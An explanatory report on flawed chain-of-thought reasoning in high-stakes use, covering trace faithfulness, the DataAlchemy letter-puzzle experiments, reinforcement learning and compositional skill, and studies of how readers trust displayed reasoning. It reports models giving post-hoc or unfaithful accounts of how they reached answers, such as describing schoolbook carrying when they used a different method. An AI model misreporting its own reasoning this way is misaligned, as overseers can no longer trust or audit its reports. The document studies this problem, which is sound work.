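# Fluent but flawed AI reasoning in high-stakes use, and what out-of-distribution testing can and cannot guarantee

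## What a reasoning trace is and how it can be flawed

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats with the longer text. Many models now write out a series of steps this way before they write an answer, and researchers call those steps a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The trace looks like a person's working, and readers tend to treat it that way, using it to check the answer or decide whether to trust it. This can mislead them, because a well-written trace can be wrong, and even a correct one may have had little influence on the answer.

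### From question to answer

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, gives a small example in which the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model divides repeatedly, keeping the remainder each time: 1071 is twice 462 plus 147, 462 is three times 147 plus 21, and 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21. When the model reaches the last division, 147 and 21 are already in the text it takes as input, so it doesn't have to work them out again.

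*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps. Each pass through the network produces one token and can perform only a fixed number of sequential computing steps, however hard the question is. Some problems need more steps than that. If the model writes down its partial results, every later pass can start from them, and the chain can grow as long as the problem requires. The paper cites an idealised theorem that a transformer (the network design behind most language models) that may write t(n) intermediate tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine t(n) steps.

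Nothing in this procedure guarantees that a step is correct. The model picks tokens in the same way whether the step is right or wrong, and once a wrong number is in the text, later steps can build on it. Current models often recheck their work and fix mistakes, but they generate the corrections by the same process, so those can be wrong too.

### What the reader gets to see

Most people who use the leading commercial models never see the raw trace. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* page describes a similar arrangement for its GPT models, in which the raw tokens stay hidden but developers can ask for a summary. Google offers optional "thought summaries" for its Gemini models. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* page, by contrast, describes an API that returns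 the chain of thought itself alongside the answer.

Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas of the reasoning. That is probably enough to follow the gist, but it may not be enough to find a fault, because the fault in a long calculation can be a single wrong unit conversion, which a summary of key ideas could omit. Many users don't read the reasoning anyway. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported that developers complained when Google replaced Gemini's raw traces with summaries. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app.

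A user can also ask the model why it gave an answer. The reply is a post-hoc explanation, which is new text written after the answer is fixed, and it need not match how the model reached that answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59. Part of the process resembled a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it got the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the one.

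Text that comes before the answer can be post-hoc in the same sense. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model can keep writing steps long after its answer is fixed. A reader cannot tell this from the text, because the steps still come before the answer, as they would if the model had used them to reach it.

### Plausible, valid, faithful

People who call a trace "good" may mean that it is plausible, valid, or faithful. A trace is plausible if its reader finds it convincing, which depends on the reader as well as the text. It is valid, in the sense that Nwadike and colleagues use, if each step is correct by the rules of the subject and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a simple picture in which information runs from the prompt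 into a faithful trace, and from the trace into the answer. If the trace is unfaithful, there is a shortcut from the prompt to the answer, and the trace no longer represents the computation behind the answer.

In an invented example, a nurse asks a model for the dose of a drug for a child who weighs 44 pounds. The drug calls for 15 mg per kilogram. The correct calculation converts 44 pounds to about 20 kg and multiplies by 15 to get 300 mg.

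| Flaw | What the model writes | Are the steps right? | Did they produce the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad step leads to a wrong answer | 44 pounds is 44 × 2.2, or about 97 kg. 97 × 15 is 1,455. Give 1,455 mg. | No. The model multiplied where it should have divided. | Yes |
| Sound steps, wrong answer | 44 pounds is about 20 kg. 20 × 15 is 300. Give 30 mg. | Yes, up to the last line | No. They lead to 300 mg. |
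| A bad step, right answer | 44 pounds is about 25 kg. 20 × 15 is 300. Give 300 mg. | No. The weight is wrong. | No. The 20 does not come from the steps. |
| A valid argument that did not produce the answer | 44 pounds is about 20 kg. 20 × 15 is 300. Give 300 mg. | Yes | No. The nurse had mentioned that a colleague drew up 300 mg, and the model took the figure from there. |

A hurried reader might find any of the four plausible. The first trace is faithful, but following it would give the child nearly five times the right dose, so faithfulness doesn't prevent errors. A pharmacist checking the last trace line by line would find no mistake. Its flaw shows only if the colleague draws up 400 mg instead and the model then recommends 400 mg with equally tidy working. Someone who compares answers with a key would pass both the third and fourth cases and learn little about what the model will do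 with the next child. A valid trace can also be so long or so full of false starts that its reader finds it unconvincing.

Real models make mistakes of these kinds. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) quotes Gemini's answer about whether the United States was founded in a leap year. The model stated the rule correctly, applied it to 1776, wrote that 1776 was a leap year, and then concluded that the country was founded in a normal year. Barez and colleagues describe a geometry problem in which a model wrongly computed the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, a few lines later and reached the right perimeter. The model never mentioned the change, and anyone who followed the written steps would have got a different result.

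Usage varies, and Barez and colleagues call a trace "faithful" only if its steps are also correct. A definition that leaves out correctness is more practical for anyone who has to approve a system, because incorrect steps and hidden causes call for different checks. Reading the trace catches many incorrect steps, but finding a hidden cause usually takes an experiment on the model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

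How often a reasoning trace goes wrong depends a good deal on what the model is working on. The range of inputs a model receives, together with how often each kind occurs, is called a distribution. Suppose someone learned to drive in Phoenix, Arizona, almost entirely on dry, wide roads, with a little rain and no ice. If she moves to Seattle, she will meet the same conditions in different proportions, with far more rain, which is a distribution shift. If she moves to northern Norway in January, the ice will be out-of-distribution (OOD) for her because she has never driven on it. An input is OOD when it differs from the training data in a way that matters for the task, so a car of a new colour would not count.

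A language model may give no sign that a question is unlike those it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues report that larger models in particular tended to keep their intermediate steps fluent even as their final answers got worse. So the quality of the prose is a poor guide to whether a question resembles the training data.

In principle, one can measure how far the questions a model will face are from its training data. People outside the company that built the model usually can't do this, because the developers of most commercial models don't publish their training data. Zhao and colleagues list this among the limits of their own work. A hospital that buys such a model can describe its own patients in detail, but it can only guess which of their cases are far from the model's training data.

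### Why high-stakes use is different

Much high-stakes work has no quick test like running code, which often shows a programmer within a minute that a model's answer is bad. An overdose, a wrongful detention or a missed tumour does serious harm, often irreversibly. Readers are also often short of time. A doctor on a night shift may have a few minutes for a decision, while a reasoning model can produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning on one problem, according to OpenAI. And people tend to consult these systems on questions they can't easily settle themselves, where they are least able to spot a bad step.

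An unfaithful trace also misleads the people who have to fix the system afterwards. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies her as a fixed sign. The car's trace shows no obstacles ahead, so the engineers who read it look for the wrong fault.

There is some evidence that high-stakes fields rely on traces anyway. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and estimated that 244 treat the trace as a way of interpreting the model. These included 16 of the 42 medical papers and 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems. These counts are small, and they cover what researchers write rather than what clinics or carmakers do.

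### "Fluent nonsense" and three lessons

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is a sophisticated form of pattern matching, limited by the training data, and not a mechanism for genuine inference. They draw this sweeping conclusion mostly from letter puzzles given to small models that they trained from scratch. The blogger Sean Goedecke doesn't think their paper is very good, and he considers whether chain-of-thought reasoning is "really" reasoning the least interesting question to ask about it.

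Language models of late 2026 prove major theorems, and separate programs check the proofs line by line. These models can reason, so the question for high-stakes use is where their errors go unnoticed.

The paper's practical advice holds up better than its thesis under that change of question. Zhao and colleagues first published it in August 2025 and released a revised version in July 2026. An appendix lists three lessons for practitioners, each containing claims that evidence could disprove.

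The paper first warns against false confidence. It says nobody should treat a chain of thought as a ready-made module for robust reasoning in medicine, finance or law. It describes reasoning that sounds right but is logically flawed as "fluent nonsense", and considers it potentially "more deceptive and damaging than an outright incorrect answer" because it makes the system look dependable. It also calls auditing by domain experts indispensable. These warnings are about how traces affect readers, but every experiment in the study ran on models. Only experiments on people can settle whether they accept more wrong answers when a trace is attached, and whether experts catch errors that others miss.

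The next lesson is to prioritise OOD testing, which means deliberately testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. The argument is that a test set that closely mirrors the training data can't show how robust a system is, so practitioners should test it with unfamiliar tasks, lengths and formats. The limits of similar test sets are hard to dispute, but a system can do well on every unfamiliar input the testers thought of and still fail on one they didn't. It is also unclear whether task, length and format are the right things to vary for a given hospital or court. Zhao and colleagues did not study changes of language or cultural context, and either could matter more.

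Their last lesson is about repairing failures with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a finished model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. In their experiments, a small amount of SFT quickly fixed a specific failure. But they describe it as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar inputs and leaves the underlying weakness in place, and they consider it unsustainable to fine-tune again for every new failure. How fair this criticism is depends on how far a given fix spreads to cases outside the new examples, and on how many cases the model used to get right and now gets wrong. Someone would have to measure both on the system in question.

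## How unfamiliar inputs produce fluent but wrong reasoning

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of secret training data by making their own. They built DataAlchemy, a small artificial environment of letter puzzles, and trained language models in it from scratch. Because they knew everything each model had been trained on, they could write test questions that differed from that data in one chosen way.

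### Letter strings and two operations

A DataAlchemy question is a string of letters, usually four in the paper's examples, followed by the names of the operations to apply to it. The operation F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. For APPL F1 F2, the model should write NCCY and the remaining operation, F2, and then the answer, CCYN.

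The string in the middle is the reasoning trace. A question with two operations needs only one such string, because the model performs the last operation as it writes the answer. The traces are therefore far shorter than a commercial model's, but a program can check every character of them.

The main measure, exact match, counts a response as correct only if both the trace and the answer are exactly right. The models scored 100% on pairs of operations from the training data. When Zhao and colleagues held back one pair, such as F2 F2, and trained models on the other three, the models scored 0.01% on the missing pair. They scored 0% on questions containing an operation they had never seen.

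The zero for unseen operations is weak evidence about reasoning, since a person who had never heard of F2 couldn't apply it either. The failure on new pairs is more informative, because those models had been trained on F2 in both first place (F2 F1) and second place (F1 F2) and still couldn't apply it twice in a row. Even the 0.01% seems to be luck. Zhao and colleagues trace it to strings such as ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA, so a model can get the right answer with the wrong operation. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 have this property, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the reported figure.

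### One failure worked by hand

The paper prints a response from a model trained only on the pair F1 F2 to the question HUSP F1 F1. F1 moves each letter forward 13 places in the alphabet, so the first F1 turns HUSP into UHFC. The second brings the total shift to 26 places, which returns every letter to where it started, so the correct answer is HUSP.

The model correctly wrote UHFC, but then gave the remaining operation as F2, although the question had F1 there. It moved the U to the end and answered HFCU. This response would be correct for HUSP F1 F2, the kind of question the model had practised. A reader who looked only at the response would find no mistake, because F2 does turn UHFC into HFCU. The reader would have to check the question to see that it never mentioned F2.

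A similar mistake could happen in a clinic. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a small model on thousands of dose calculations, all for children whose weight the staff had recorded in pounds. The model learns to divide the weight by 2.2 and multiply by 15 mg per kg. Then a nurse enters a weight of 20 kg. The model writes that 20 divided by 2.2 is about 9.1 kg, multiplies by 15 and recommends 136 mg, less than half the correct dose of 300 mg. The arithmetic is right, and the layout is the same as usual.

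The training data can explain fairly simply why a model follows the pattern instead of the question. In the HUSP model's training data, the same pair followed every string, so the names F1 and F2 carried no information and a model could have ignored them without making any errors in training. Holding back only F2 F2 leaves a subtler gap. In the other three pairs, F1 always follows an F2 in first place, so the rule "after F2, do F1" fits the training data as well as the rule the researchers intended. This is probably part of why the failure was so complete, and a larger set of operations might have given a different result.

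The DataAlchemy models also had no way to express doubt. Every training example ended in an answer, so the most probable continuation of any question was a tidy reasoning trace followed by an answer. Commercial models can express uncertainty, but they don't always do so when they should.

### Right steps with wrong answers, and the reverse

Zhao and colleagues also scored the steps and the answers separately. Some of these tests used a further operation, F3, which reverses the string.

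| Pairs in the training data | Pair in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F3 | F3 F2 | 0% | 0% |
| F3 F2 | F2 F3 | 0% | 0% |

The steps were perfect even though almost no answers were correct, because the only step in these traces is the result of the first operation. The models got that result right, then applied the wrong operation to get the answer, as in the HUSP case.

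A model can give perfect answers with no correct steps because F1 and F2 commute, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. F1 changes each letter regardless of its position, and F2 moves the letters regardless of what they are. For HUSP F2 F1, the correct first step is to move the first letter to the end, which gives USPH. Rotating the alphabet then gives HFCU. A model trained only on F1 F2 rotates the alphabet first, so it writes UHFC instead of USPH, but it still reaches HFCU after moving the first letter.

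With F3, the order does matter. Reversing HUSP and then moving the first letter to the end gives SUHP, but doing these steps in the opposite order gives HPSU. Models trained on one order of F2 and F3 got every answer wrong on the other. They had appeared to succeed with F1 and F2 only because those two operations give the same result in either order.

Such accidents can hide a fault from anyone who scores only answers. For example, a billing system might always add tax before it applies a discount. As long as every discount is a percentage, the totals are right, because the order of percentage changes doesn't affect the result. But if a customer uses a $5 voucher on a $100 item, and the voucher should come off before 20% tax, the system charges $115 instead of $114.

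Zhao and colleagues describe the traces with wrong steps and right answers as unfaithful. These traces are invalid, since the step isn't the one the question called for. But if the model reached HFCU by shifting the UHFC it had just written, the trace reflects how it got the answer and is faithful. Changing the middle string and checking whether the answer changes too would show whether the model used that string.

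### New letters, new lengths and stray symbols

Unfamiliar letters produced stranger traces. The researchers asked one model, which had seen only strings made of the letters A to M, to apply F2 and then F1 to NNNQ. F2 should give NNQN, and F1 should then give AADA. For the first step, the model wrote AACE, which is unrelated to the question but uses only letters from its training data. It then applied F1 correctly to get NNPR. Across these tests, exact match fell from 100% to 0%, and it fell just as far when the strings contained familiar letters in a new order.

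Changing the string length had the same effect. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 100% on four letters and 0% on two, three, five and six. Given IGLLQ F1 F2, a model should first write VTYYD and then answer TYYDV. One wrote TYY and answered TYYV, which has four letters, like every answer in its training data. Performance on other lengths improved when the researchers packed the training strings together so that the models saw varying lengths.

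Changing the number of steps could also produce a wrong answer. A model trained only to apply F1 twice was asked to apply it once to AABD. Its eight-letter trace ended in the correct answer, NNOQ, but the model then applied F1 again and answered AABD, the string it had started from.

To test changes of format, Zhao and colleagues inserted meaningless symbols into the questions, or deleted or replaced symbols at random. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise rose from 5% to 30%. Insertions lowered it most, and changes to the letters and operation names lowered it more than changes elsewhere. Some of these changes affect more than format. Deleting a letter from APPL leaves a three-letter string, which these models get wrong anyway, and deleting an operation changes what the question asks. The test therefore mixes sensitivity to format with the failures on length and number of steps.

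### How far the letter puzzles carry

Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a toy model like this can't support broad conclusions about reasoning models. He was writing about the paper's first version, whose model had about 600,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. He accepts that a model of that size can learn to apply operations in sequence, but doubts that it can break a learned sequence into its separate operations. He sees no reason to expect the same results from models with 1, 10 or 100 billion parameters.

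He also argues that the task is computation rather than reasoning. A model that reasons has to choose between approaches, and in real traces the model often writes "wait" and tries something else. The letter traces don't allow for that. Finally, he objects that Zhao and colleagues never compare their models with people, who also rely on templates and often do badly outside their own field.

The lack of a human comparison weakens the claim that the models' reasoning is a mirage, because much human reasoning might fail the same test. It matters less to someone approving a dosing tool, who needs to know how often the tool is wrong and can measure the staff's error rate separately. Much high-stakes work is computation, in that it consists of following a set procedure correctly, so failures at computation are worth knowing about. Goedecke is right, though, that a model able to review its work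 might have detected that F2 wasn't in the HUSP question, but DataAlchemy can't show how often that would happen.

In the revised paper, Zhao and colleagues address the objection about size by training models of two designs from scratch, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The larger models failed in the same ways, which shows that more parameters alone don't help. But a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on letter puzzles is very different from a language model of the same size that has learned from an enormous amount of text.

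LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two already trained language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, both scored 100% on familiar pairs of operations after being fine-tuned on the puzzles. On new pairs, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B 0.01%. After training on questions with two operations, neither model got more than 0.3% right on questions with one or three. At the lowest noise level, 5%, exact match dropped to 32% for LLaMA3-8B and 10% for Qwen3-14B.

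These figures measure a habit the two models acquired during fine-tuning, not what they had learned from text. Before fine-tuning, their answers to the puzzles were random, as expected, since nobody had told them what F1 meant. The fine-tuning then ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each. That is about three million examples in one rigid format, enough to give a model a very strong habit. A fairer test of general ability would explain the two operations in plain English and skip the fine-tuning. *GSM-Symbolic*, which gave language models altered maths problems, and *The Illusion of Thinking*, which gave them increasingly complex puzzles, come closer to such a test. The large-model results are best read as a warning about heavy training on a narrow task.

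### Learning to combine skills

The DataAlchemy models learned by imitating examples that included the correct trace. Developers of reasoning models also use reinforcement learning (RL), which doesn't require showing the model the steps. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran an experiment similar enough to DataAlchemy for a useful comparison. They wrote 25 functions that change a string, for example by removing its vowels or reversing it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, to apply each function by itself. Then they split the functions into two groups and trained the model with RL on problems that nested two functions from one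 group. The test problems used functions from the other group, so every combination was new to the model.

After reinforcement learning, the model solved 64% of the new two-function problems. Its accuracy rose from about 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although it had never trained on problems with more than two functions.

For comparison, Yuan and colleagues had the model solve the same two-function problems and fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions, a method called rejection fine-tuning. That version reached only 15% on new two-function problems and never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems. So the training method probably accounts for much of the collapse in DataAlchemy.

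Imitation doesn't always do so badly. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, invented thousands of biographies and asked questions that follow links between people, such as the occupation of the business partner of a company's chief editor. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary supervised training answered 90% of questions correctly when it had practised the same chain of links, and 76% when the chain was new but the links were familiar. Accuracy fell to 18% only when a chain contained a kind of link the model had never practised.

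Cheng and colleagues' model scored 76% on much the same kind of novelty on which the DataAlchemy models scored 0.01%. Cheng and colleagues used 39 kinds of link where DataAlchemy had two operations, and they started from a pretrained language model, which DataAlchemy did not. Either difference could explain the gap, and the two experiments can't separate their effects. But models that write out their steps plainly don't always score near zero on this kind of novelty.

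### What has to be in place first

RL seems to need a model that already has the basic skills. The questions in the biography experiment required the model to recall some facts from training and to find others in the prompt. When Cheng and colleagues taught both skills separately and then applied RL to questions that needed both, the model did more than twice as well on unfamiliar kinds of link as it did after further supervised training. If either skill was missing, RL achieved little. Yuan and colleagues found something similar when they tried their string-trained model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Practice at nesting string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown, but a model that hadn't learned them failed completely.

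It is less clear whether the model also needs examples that combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate maths skills made models good at each one, often scoring above 69%, but rarely helped on problems that needed two together. Yuan and colleagues found the same with single string functions and suggest that such training never rewards combining them. Yet in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained on six programming skills one at a time then solved 60–70% of tasks that combined them in new ways. The paper's explanation is that programs can often be joined by merging their parts, whereas a maths problem may require a new idea.

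Other results suggest that supervised training must include some multi-step examples before RL can help with longer problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL helped a model with problems of three to five parts only if its supervised training had included some two-part problems. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, taught models to write small programs that transform grids. When the supervised examples contained only single-step programs, RL produced no two-step solutions. Adding a modest number of two-step examples helped, provided that no single operation could replace the two steps. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally would not qualify, because one rotation gives the same result.

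These findings may be compatible, because RL strengthens successful attempts and so needs some successes to start from. Yuan and colleagues' starting model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, but Ma and Anand's single-step models solved at most 2.2% of two-step tasks, even with 64 attempts per task.

RL can still go well beyond what the starting model does in practice. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model on single steps in an invented rewriting game. For example, one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". They limited response length so that the harder problems could not be solved one step at a time. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts because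 it had learned to merge several steps into one valid move, such as turning "bae" straight into "a".

This worked only if the original training data contained consecutive simplifying steps. A similar share of simplifying steps wasn't enough when they were scattered among other moves. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a comparable result on logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model.

Their experiment also shows how training can put bad steps into a trace. The reward depended on the format and the final symbol, so a model was not penalized for an invalid step if its answer was right. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model on successful attempts, including their invalid steps, and most of the shortcuts it produced were invalid. RL kept invalid steps rare because it compared successes with failures on the same problem and discouraged whatever was more common in the failures.

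That safeguard depends on bad steps leading to wrong answers. In the DataAlchemy case where F1 and F2 commute, the wrong step gives the right answer every time, so a reward for correct answers would never remove it.

### Where combining still fails

Longer chains remain harder. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used RL to train models on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models found at least one correct solution to 94–98% of four-number puzzles, 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number puzzles. A user who relies on a single answer would get a correct one less often.

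More training on combined problems helps. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of maths problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. Compared with reinforcement learning on single problems, this raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training the skills separately helps less with combined tasks.

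The shape of a problem can matter as much as its length. To make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, a player can write 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but a model writing from left to right has to write "8 ÷" before it has worked out the part in brackets. Park and colleagues' smallest model was right 61% of the time when it proposed a solution that divided one number by a combination of the other three, compared with 88% when its solution divided one pair of numbers by another. The gap was smaller in the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, at 80% against 91%.

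Park and colleagues found a hint of the same weakness in a model that writes formal mathematical proofs. After RL, proofs with the harder part last were less common in the model's output than in its supervised training data. They call this evidence preliminary because they examined an existing model and couldn't rule out other causes.

Problems that need a new method are even harder. Both *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* report near-zero accuracy on them after RL, even where the same training greatly improved familiar skills.

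The errors that remain after RL also tend to differ from those before it. In the string experiment, most failures had come from ignoring one of the functions or misreading how they were nested. After RL on two-function problems, the model usually set the problem up correctly and then misapplied a single function. Cheng and colleagues found that the first error moved from about a fifth of the way through the chain to nearly three-quarters. Someone who checks only the plan and the first few steps could miss both a misapplied function and an error late in the chain.

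### What is established about current models

The largest models in these experiments had about 30 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial system. Even so, models with 8 billion parameters or fewer learned new combinations in several of the experiments, which is enough to reject the idea that written reasoning can only repeat combinations from the training data. Today's strongest models, which prove major theorems, clearly do much more.

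DataAlchemy shows that a model can follow a procedure it practised in training instead of the one the question requires, while writing steps that look correct. The experiments don't measure how often current commercial models do this with real patients or contracts. Neither the 0.01% rate from models trained on two operations on letters nor the 64% rate from a model trained to nest string functions can be applied to a hospital.

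The circumstances in which models failed are a better guide than the failure rates. There is reason for suspicion when a case closely resembles a common one but needs a different step, or when a calculation is long or depends on a skill the model may never have learned. Reinforcement learning and larger models have reduced some of these failures, but none of the experiments found a point at which the failures stop.

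## What lay readers do with flawed reasoning

Several research groups have tested Zhao and colleagues' warning about fluent nonsense on people with no special training in the task. The results support only part of the warning. People usually agree with a model more often when they see its reasoning, but in the most direct test of the warning, people who saw the reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than people who didn't.

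### Trust and false acceptance

Whether trusting a model more does harm depends on which answers people trust. If the model is right 95 times out of 100, someone who ignores it may well do worse than someone who follows it.

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that readers accept, and the correct acceptance rate is the share of right answers they accept. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on both, and someone who rejects everything scores 0% on both, though neither has told right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the two rates measures this ability, because appropriate reliance requires a high correct acceptance rate and a low false acceptance rate.

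*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) observes that research on written AI explanations still concentrates on trust and reliance, and seldom measures whether decisions improve. Even improved decisions can be misleading evidence that explanations help. According to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), most earlier studies that found explanations helpful used AI systems much more accurate than the people they advised, so people could improve simply by agreeing with the AI more often. When the researchers instead paired people with an AI of similar ability, explanations made people rely on it more, even when its recommendations were wrong.

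### An experiment with exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both rates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. These participants would know the basics but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

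There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, another also saw R1's full trace, and another saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw post-hoc explanations, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after R1 had answered. One-sided explanations argued that the answer was correct, while two-sided explanations argued for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
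|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The full trace raised acceptance of correct answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. This fits poorly with the paper's abstract, which describes reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and as increasing acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. One-sided explanations did raise both rates, but a trace that only persuaded people would also have raised acceptance of wrong answers. People who saw the trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw two-sided explanations, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer.

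The paper's measure of harm doesn't support the abstract either. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 41.9% among readers who saw the full trace and 47.3% among those who saw only the answer, the highest of the five groups. The researchers suggest that the answer-only readers had too little information to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably true, but it implies that the other readers got something useful from the trace.

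This measure also depends on how often the model is wrong, which in the experiment was half the time. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and readers accept answers at the rates in the table. They would accept 27 wrong answers with or without the trace. With the trace, they would accept about 712 right answers instead of 574, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong would fall from 4.5% to 3.7%. But the same number of patients would get a wrong dose, so a hospital should look at the false acceptance rate itself.

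Two-sided explanations produced the lowest false acceptance rate. By Palod and colleagues' own figures, both these explanations and the summaries raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, although they say only the two-sided format did. Readers of two-sided explanations accepted fewer right answers than readers of the full trace, probably because they had just read an argument against each one. The lower false acceptance rate is worth that loss if accepting a wrong dose is much worse than rechecking a right one.

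All of these differences are uncertain. Each rate comes from about 100 judgments by about 25 people, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, and somewhat more if some participants were generally more trusting than others. The rise in correct acceptance with the full trace is only just outside that margin, and the seven-point advantage of two-sided explanations over the bare answer is well inside it. The data are also consistent with traces raising false acceptance by ten points. The main text reports no significance tests.

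Participants also said how familiar they were with each problem. Among those who thought they might solve it given time, accuracy was 47.4% with the AI's answer alone, 61.7% with the full trace and 64.0% with a two-sided explanation. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, the figures were 46.7%, 58.9% and 56.7%, respectively. Those who said they knew the answer did best with the AI's answer alone, at 80.0%, compared with 63.6% with the full trace. Perhaps reading the trace led some of them to doubt what they knew, but this group was small, and some of its percentages could come from as few as 13 judgments.

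### The pull of a bare answer

People in the exam experiment accepted more than half of the wrong answers without seeing any reasoning. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows how strongly an answer alone can affect people. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that a small language model almost always got wrong and told the model to answer briefly.

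In the first experiment, people without access to the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. A replication that used stored wrong answers found a drop from 44% to 3%. When no money was at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have got questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

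The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. When it appeared automatically, "I don't know" fell from 35% of responses to 1%.

Participants with AI did a little better when they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. They got 14–17% right, up from 7–11% without the stakes, but still far below the 27–33% for people without AI who faced the same stakes. Marcoccia and colleagues used an AI that was nearly always wrong, and they note that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

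Given these results, a hospital testing the effect of displayed reasoning needs a comparison group that sees only the AI's answer. If it compares staff who see both the answer and the reasoning with staff who have no AI, it may blame the reasoning for mistakes that the answer alone would have caused.

### Knowing something the AI doesn't

A nurse may know that a child vomited up the last dose when this isn't in the record the model reads. She then has a good reason to overrule the model, and the question is whether reading its reasoning makes her less likely to do so.

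Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, created an artificial version of this situation by asking 752 people to act as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. This rating carried the most weight in the formula that determined the correct decision.

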